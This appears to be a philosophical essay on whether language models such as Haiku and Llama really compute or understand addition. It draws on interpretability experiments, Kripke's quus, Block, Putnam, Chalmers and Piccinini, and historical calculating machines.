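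Another of their experiments separates finding the right formula from doing the arithmetic. The models turned a word problem into a formula, such as (a − b − c) × d, and then applied it to new numbers. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest input had 13 digits. The formulas were the same in both cases, so most of the additional failures must have come from the arithmetic.

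With the newest models, wrong answers are even weaker evidence, by a wide margin, that a model lacks the rule of addition. The best of these models get most 1,000-digit sums right when they can write out their working, although sums that long must be very rare in training text. One would expect this from a system that knows a general procedure and occasionally slips.

### Sudden collapse and gradual decline

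A system that adds by an exact method can still fail suddenly if the method has a hard limit. A calculator with an eight-digit display adds perfectly up to its limit and then fails completely. Zarechnev's tiny network, with its ten position codes, could fail just as suddenly. Barman and colleagues, however, expect a system that follows a rule to get gradually worse as memory or precision runs out, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it has learned something narrower.

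A gradual decline isn't a reliable sign of a rule either. A model that relied on familiar examples would also get gradually worse if longer sums became steadily rarer in its training text. Qwen3-32B's accuracy declined gradually when it was given the rule, although most of its records showed it wasn't following that rule.

The number length at which accuracy collapses is more informative than how it falls. In the small models, accuracy dropped just past the longest training numbers, which suggests that training set the limit. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on numbers of up to 10, 15 and 20 digits. If the collapse moved with the training length, the limit would come from training rather than the model's design. The model's method might still be exact for the columns it had learned to find.

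### What the mechanism can settle

Quirke and Barez's one-layer network is about as close as a real system comes to following quus. Someone who had tried only sums without long carries would think the network could add. A researcher who knew its method could predict, without testing it, that the network would fail on 445 + 555.

Knowing the mechanism can therefore rule out many rivals to addition that correct answers can't. To follow Kripke's original quus, a network would need a part that detects numbers of 57 or more and replaces the sum with 5. Researchers can look for this part, which would implement Lewis's extra clause, and try to switch it off. They can search a small network thoroughly, but in a model such as Haiku they could miss a rare exception in the activity that the features don't explain.

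The mechanism cannot rule out a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the network to process, because computing that version would require no extra part. It also cannot show whether the one-layer network adds imperfectly or computes some other function perfectly, since both descriptions imply the same answer to every sum. We call its answer to 445 + 555 a mistake because Quirke and Barez trained it to add.

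## Lookup tables, approximation and accounts of what computation is

Knowing how a network gets from 36 + 59 to 95 doesn't settle whether to call the process computing. People who say it isn't usually have some requirement in mind. They may require the network to do more than look up stored answers, to go through steps that correspond to a calculation, to carry out every step exactly, or to understand addition. Some machines that everyone agrees can calculate fail one or more of these requirements.

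### Block's machine with a stored reply for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would seem as intelligent as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

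Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but not that an intelligent system must work as people do. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us, and then learned that their minds worked very differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. By this reasoning, it doesn't count against Haiku that it adds without carrying, though it would if Haiku had stored every sum whole.

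He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but the intelligence in them is his opponents'. In the same way, a model that repeated sums from its training text would only be reproducing other people's arithmetic.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, in reply to Block, that whether the machine is intelligent depends on its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

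Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models. Deep networks can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels, but Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Block's machine because they can combine patterns into new text. The size of the table is an important part of the evidence for a real model, unlike an imagined one.

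### How fast a table of sums grows

There are 10ᵈ whole numbers with up to d digits, counting 0, so a table of every sum of two such numbers needs 10²ᵈ entries. For ten digits that is 10²⁰ entries, which would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives at one byte per digit. For 40 digits it is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Storing 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 as one entry would only halve these figures.

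The column method needs just 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. That number stays the same however long the numbers are, but the method has to look up one entry per column and pass on the carry. There are also methods in between, which add several digits at a time. With blocks of k digits, the table needs 2 × 10²ᵏ entries. For two 12-digit numbers, the options include:

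| Digits per block | Entries in the table | Lookups per sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 million | 4 |
| 6 | 2 trillion | 2 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 1 |

The last row has no incoming carry, which halves its table. Each row makes a different trade between memory and number of steps, and no row marks the point where retrieval ends and calculation begins. Only the last row stores whole sums, so the methods in the rows above it can produce sums that nobody has put in the table.

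If each range of sizes needed its own feature, Haiku's method for 36 + 59 would grow faster than the column table but more slowly than a full table as numbers got longer. The column table doesn't grow at all, and a full table grows by a factor of 100 per digit. Haiku's last-digit pathway needs at most 100 pairs of digits, whatever the length of the numbers. The rough pathway has to distinguish sums about ten apart, which takes about 20 ranges for two-digit numbers. Each extra digit multiplies the number of ranges by ten, so ten-digit numbers would need 2 billion. This is only an estimate, and a network that held the size as one precise quantity wouldn't need separate ranges.

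The size argument doesn't rule out a table of two-digit sums, which would fit easily in any large model. Swapping Haiku's 6-and-9 feature changed the year in a citation, which is better evidence that Haiku doesn't rely only on such a table.

### Whether a rock could add

Counting the lookup and combination of small facts as computing raises the question of what doesn't count. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every simple computation that runs through a series of states without taking any input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument and answers it.

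Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, so he can divide the period into seven different one-minute stages. He calls the odd stages A and the even ones B, and so counts the rock as a machine that alternates between those two states. One could make the rock "add" in the same way, by labelling the first minute "36 + 59", the second "5, carry 1" and the third "95". John Searle argued similarly that his wall could be running the word processor WordStar, and concluded that computation depends on how an observer interprets a system. If they are right, Haiku computes 36 + 59 only in the sense that a rock labelled this way does.

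Chalmers replies that a computation also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. The labels on the rock describe a single run, and nothing about the rock ensures that it would have reached "87" if it had started at "36 + 51". A calculator would have reached "87" because its states cause one another in the right way for every input it accepts.

This requirement is weaker than it looks. Chalmers describes one machine that outputs 0 for every input, and another that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Suppose the first machine also keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial with enough settings. We can then match its states to the prime tester's so that it meets every requirement about what would happen with other inputs, even though it tests nothing. Likewise, a table of whole sums with such a record and dial would count as carrying out the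 column method.

His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state consists of several components. Each component must change as the procedure requires, whatever values the others have, and must occupy its own region of the physical system. In the column method, one component might hold the carry. If someone changed it from 1 to 0 during 36 + 59 and left the rest alone, the tens digit should change from 9 to 8. A table of whole sums has no separate component for the carry that could be changed in this way.

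Chalmers admits that some absurd systems still meet his criteria for implementing a computation. In one, every component records the previous state of all the components. With three components, the system would triple in size at every step and soon outgrow the known universe.

Intervening on a network tests the kind of condition Chalmers sets. When researchers suppressed Haiku's last-digit features, the size features mostly stayed the same and the answer remained in the nineties. So Haiku plausibly carries out a procedure with separate components for size and last digit. But the evidence covers only a few combinations, and Chalmers requires the right result for all of them.

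Chalmers's requirement of separate regions is harder to meet, because features in a network often share neurons. He leaves open whether a weaker kind of independence would be enough, since ordinary computers can also move data around in memory. Being able to change one feature without disturbing another seems a reasonable substitute for separate regions.

Chalmers holds that a system can carry out several computations at once. Williams and colleagues similarly question whether a network has one true division into parts, because mechanisms exist at several levels. Llama 3.1 could therefore be both adding on circles and applying rules about remainders at once.

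Chalmers also accepts that nearly everything computes something, if only something trivial. On his account, saying that Haiku computes tells us little about it unless we add that it computes sums by a particular procedure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a stricter proposal, made by Anderson and Piccinini in 2024, that every physical state standing for a given step must be equally informative about the steps that follow. A rock warming in the sun doesn't meet this condition, because its exact temperature shows how far the supposed computation has got, which the label "0" or "1" doesn't. Applied to Llama 3.1, the proposal suggests that activity standing for 14 should have the same consequences whether it came from 6 + 8 or from a question about months. The swaps between such questions often worked but also often failed, so the model seems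 to meet the condition only in part.

### Piccinini's account of computing mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini restricts computation to a narrower class of systems. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do, and whose own function is to process states according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between the states, so the same computation could run on gears or transistors. Rocks and hurricanes don't qualify, because their parts have no such functions.

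On this account, the rule need not be the one taught in school. A network that combines a rough size with an exact last digit would compute sums if doing so is its function. It is harder to say what gives a trained network a function. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives it one, because training selects internal states for their effects. That seems plausible for a network trained only on correct sums. It is less clear for one trained to predict all kinds of text, though a feature that mainly helps to predict correct sums could still have that function.

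Defining computation by a system's purpose also allows for mistakes. Suppose a model answers 85 to 36 + 59, instead of 95. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a purely causal account treats a malfunctioning computer as computing some other mathematical function. On Piccinini's account, the computer has failed to complete the computation correctly, which is closer to how people talk about calculators and models.

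Other philosophers hold that there is no computation without representation, so they would also require Haiku's internal activity to stand for numbers or their properties. The feature for "ends in 5" is a good candidate for such a representation, since it depends on the last digits and helps determine the answer. On Piccinini's account, a system can compute whether or not its states stand for anything.

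### Machines that add by unusual methods

The first version of the IBM 1620, a computer introduced in 1959, had no ordinary adding circuit. It looked up each pair of digits in a 100-entry table in its memory, where a mark on an entry showed that the pair produced a carry. Programs could overwrite the table. Changing the entry for 6 + 9 from 5 to 4, while keeping the carry mark, would have made 36 + 59 come out as 94. Researchers made a similar change to Haiku when they replaced its 6-and-9 feature. Users joked that the 1620's code name, CADET, stood for "Can't Add, Doesn't Even Try", but nobody seriously doubted that the machine computed sums.

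A carry-select adder, a standard design for fast circuits, works out the higher digits both with and without a carry before it is known which is right. In decimal terms, it would add the tens of 36 and 59 twice, getting 8 without a carry and 9 with one, while another part of the circuit added the units. Since the units produce a carry, the circuit would then select the 9 and discard the 8. Half of its work on the tens is always discarded in this way. Like Haiku, it works on different parts of the answer at the same time.

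Some machines have represented numbers by their remainders. The Soviet K-340A computer did so in the 1960s, and some cryptographic hardware still does. With remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, 36 becomes (1, 3, 10) and 59 becomes (3, 4, 7). Adding each pair and taking the remainder again gives (4, 7, 4), which stands for 95. No carry passes from one remainder to another, so the three additions can happen at once, but it is hard to tell from the remainders how large a number is.

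None of these machines follows the school method step by step, though the 1620 does work through the columns in the usual order. They all compute sums according to both Chalmers's and Piccinini's accounts. Using an unfamiliar method, a lookup table or parallel parts is therefore a poor reason to say that a language model doesn't compute.

### When a rough step gives an exact answer

Haiku's rough pathway differs from these additions because it is imprecise. But an imprecise step can belong to an exact procedure. Let e be a rough estimate of a sum and r its exact last digit. The answer is

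r + 10 × round((e − r) / 10).

With e = 92 and r = 5, the fraction is 8.7, which rounds to 9 and gives 95. Rounding removes any error in e smaller than 5. This is a simplified version of what Haiku seems to do.

Remainder-based hardware can use the same trick. To turn (4, 7, 4) back into an ordinary number, a standard method multiplies the remainders by fixed constants, which gives 6, 6 and 9 after again taking remainders. It then calculates

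143 × 6 + 91 × 6 + 77 × 9 = 2,097.

This is too large by some multiple of 1,001. To find the multiple, the machine adds 6/7, 6/11 and 9/13. Even with each fraction rounded to one decimal place, the total is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.1, and its whole part, 2, means the excess is 2 × 1,001 = 2,002. Subtracting that leaves exactly 95. A rough total could give the wrong multiple if the true total were very close to a whole number, so designers restrict the range of numbers to prevent this.

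Intel's first Pentium processors, from 1993, used approximate steps to divide. The chip looked up each digit of the answer in a table, using only the first few bits of the numbers involved. If a digit was slightly wrong, later digits could correct it because they could be negative. For example, someone dividing 57 by 3 in decimal could start with 2 tens, which is too many, and correct this with −1 in the units, giving 20 − 1 = 19.

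But the table lacked five entries that the chip sometimes needed. When it needed one of them, the chip used 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that this would happen about once in 9 billion random divisions. Ordinary testing could easily miss an error that rare, but checking the table would have found it. The chip did what its circuits determined, as would a machine built to compute a function like quus. People still said that it divided and sometimes got the answer wrong, which fits Piccinini's account better than a purely causal one.

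Piccinini goes further and counts some processes as computation even when their results are inexact. According to *Physical Computation*, a review of his book from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, analogue computation in his sense uses continuous quantities that can be measured only within a margin of error, so it wouldn't need a last digit to correct its result.

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal activity, from its content, which is what that activity stands for. In the case of "near 92", only the content is approximate. The vehicle is a definite set of numbers, and Haiku's layers multiply and add them much as they do any others. Similarly, a computer can store the range "between 90 and 94" and compute with it precisely.

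An approximate step therefore doesn't disqualify a procedure as computation, provided its errors stay within the range a later step can correct. Chip designers try to prove this in advance, though they can fail, as they did with the Pentium. Nobody has proved it for Haiku, but it correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in that one format, so any errors in the rough pathway didn't make those answers wrong.

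### Computing, following a rule and understanding

The IBM 1620 computed sums without understanding them, so evidence that a model computes is not enough to show that it understands addition. Following a rule is different from both, because it requires a standard by which some answers are wrong, and a list of past answers can't supply one.

In people, too, computing sums correctly is different from understanding addition. Someone who has learned the column method for unfamiliar symbols could follow its rules and produce correct sums without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. A mathematician who carelessly writes 85 for 36 + 59 understands addition but has computed this sum incorrectly.

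Beckmann and Queloz, whose later paper argued that understanding can rest on many parallel mechanisms, treat understanding as a matter of grasping connections. They distinguish three levels in language models:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and amplifying it made the model claim to be the bridge.
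- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, or keeps track of a changing situation. A small network trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board, and editing its record of the board changed which moves it made.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a compact mechanism that produces them and also works for new cases.

Haiku's completion of the *Polymer* citation seems to involve the first two levels, because the same 6-and-9 feature responds to plain sums, tables and citations, and the year the journal began is a fact about the world. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the third level is the network that first memorised remainders after division by 113 and later worked them out on circles. They argue that the network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, since its method rests on true geometric facts,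 unifies many separate sums and extends to new ones.

By that standard, the 1620 comes close to understanding addition too. Its table and carry circuits are compact, rest on facts about numbers and work for sums that nobody has tried. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its method, whereas engineers built the 1620's method into it. But then an exact copy of the network would not understand addition if someone had typed in its weights by hand, which is an odd result for an account based on mechanisms.

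The remainder network seems better described as computing by a general method but having little to connect that method to. It has no concept of quantity or counting, and it can't recognise a situation that calls for addition. Haiku's method is less general, as far as anyone has shown, but Haiku applies addition more widely.

Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about ordinary addition in language models, which they describe as a collection of tricks that together determine the answer. In a footnote, they compare Haiku's mechanisms for the last digit and the last two digits to the way people carry when adding. That comparison is weak because the labelled graph contains no step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

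They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed in the model, from fluid understanding, which would let it work out a new principle for a new kind of problem. GPT-4's difficulty with sums in base 11, which differ from ordinary sums only in when a column carries, is a failure of fluid understanding. This is a good reason to say that GPT-4 computed ordinary sums without fully understanding them.

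### The sceptics' best case

The sceptics' case is strongest when they drop the claim that models store whole sums. They can accept the two pathways, the rules and the circles, and still object that nothing in the model reliably selects the most trustworthy mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz supply much of this argument themselves. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general methods, which work in parallel without central control. The output combines the results of many such mechanisms, some much more reliable than others.

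A language model can have a sound method and still get the answer wrong. Researchers found a circuit that correctly tracks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can outweigh it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

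Arithmetic provides similar cases. Llama 3 8B had rules that fitted the subtractions it got wrong, but those rules didn't give the right answer enough support. Llama 3.1 often had the correct sum for a month question and still named the wrong month. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases. A person who doubts that 36 + 59 is 85 can check by counting up from 59.

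This is a good argument against assuming that a model understands addition because it gets sums right, and against trusting it on unfamiliar sums. It is a much weaker argument that the model doesn't compute, because neither Chalmers nor Piccinini requires computation to have a single method or a central controller. A carry-select adder also produces alternative answers in parallel, but its designers made sure that the carry always selects the right one, whereas training doesn't guarantee that a language model will select correctly.
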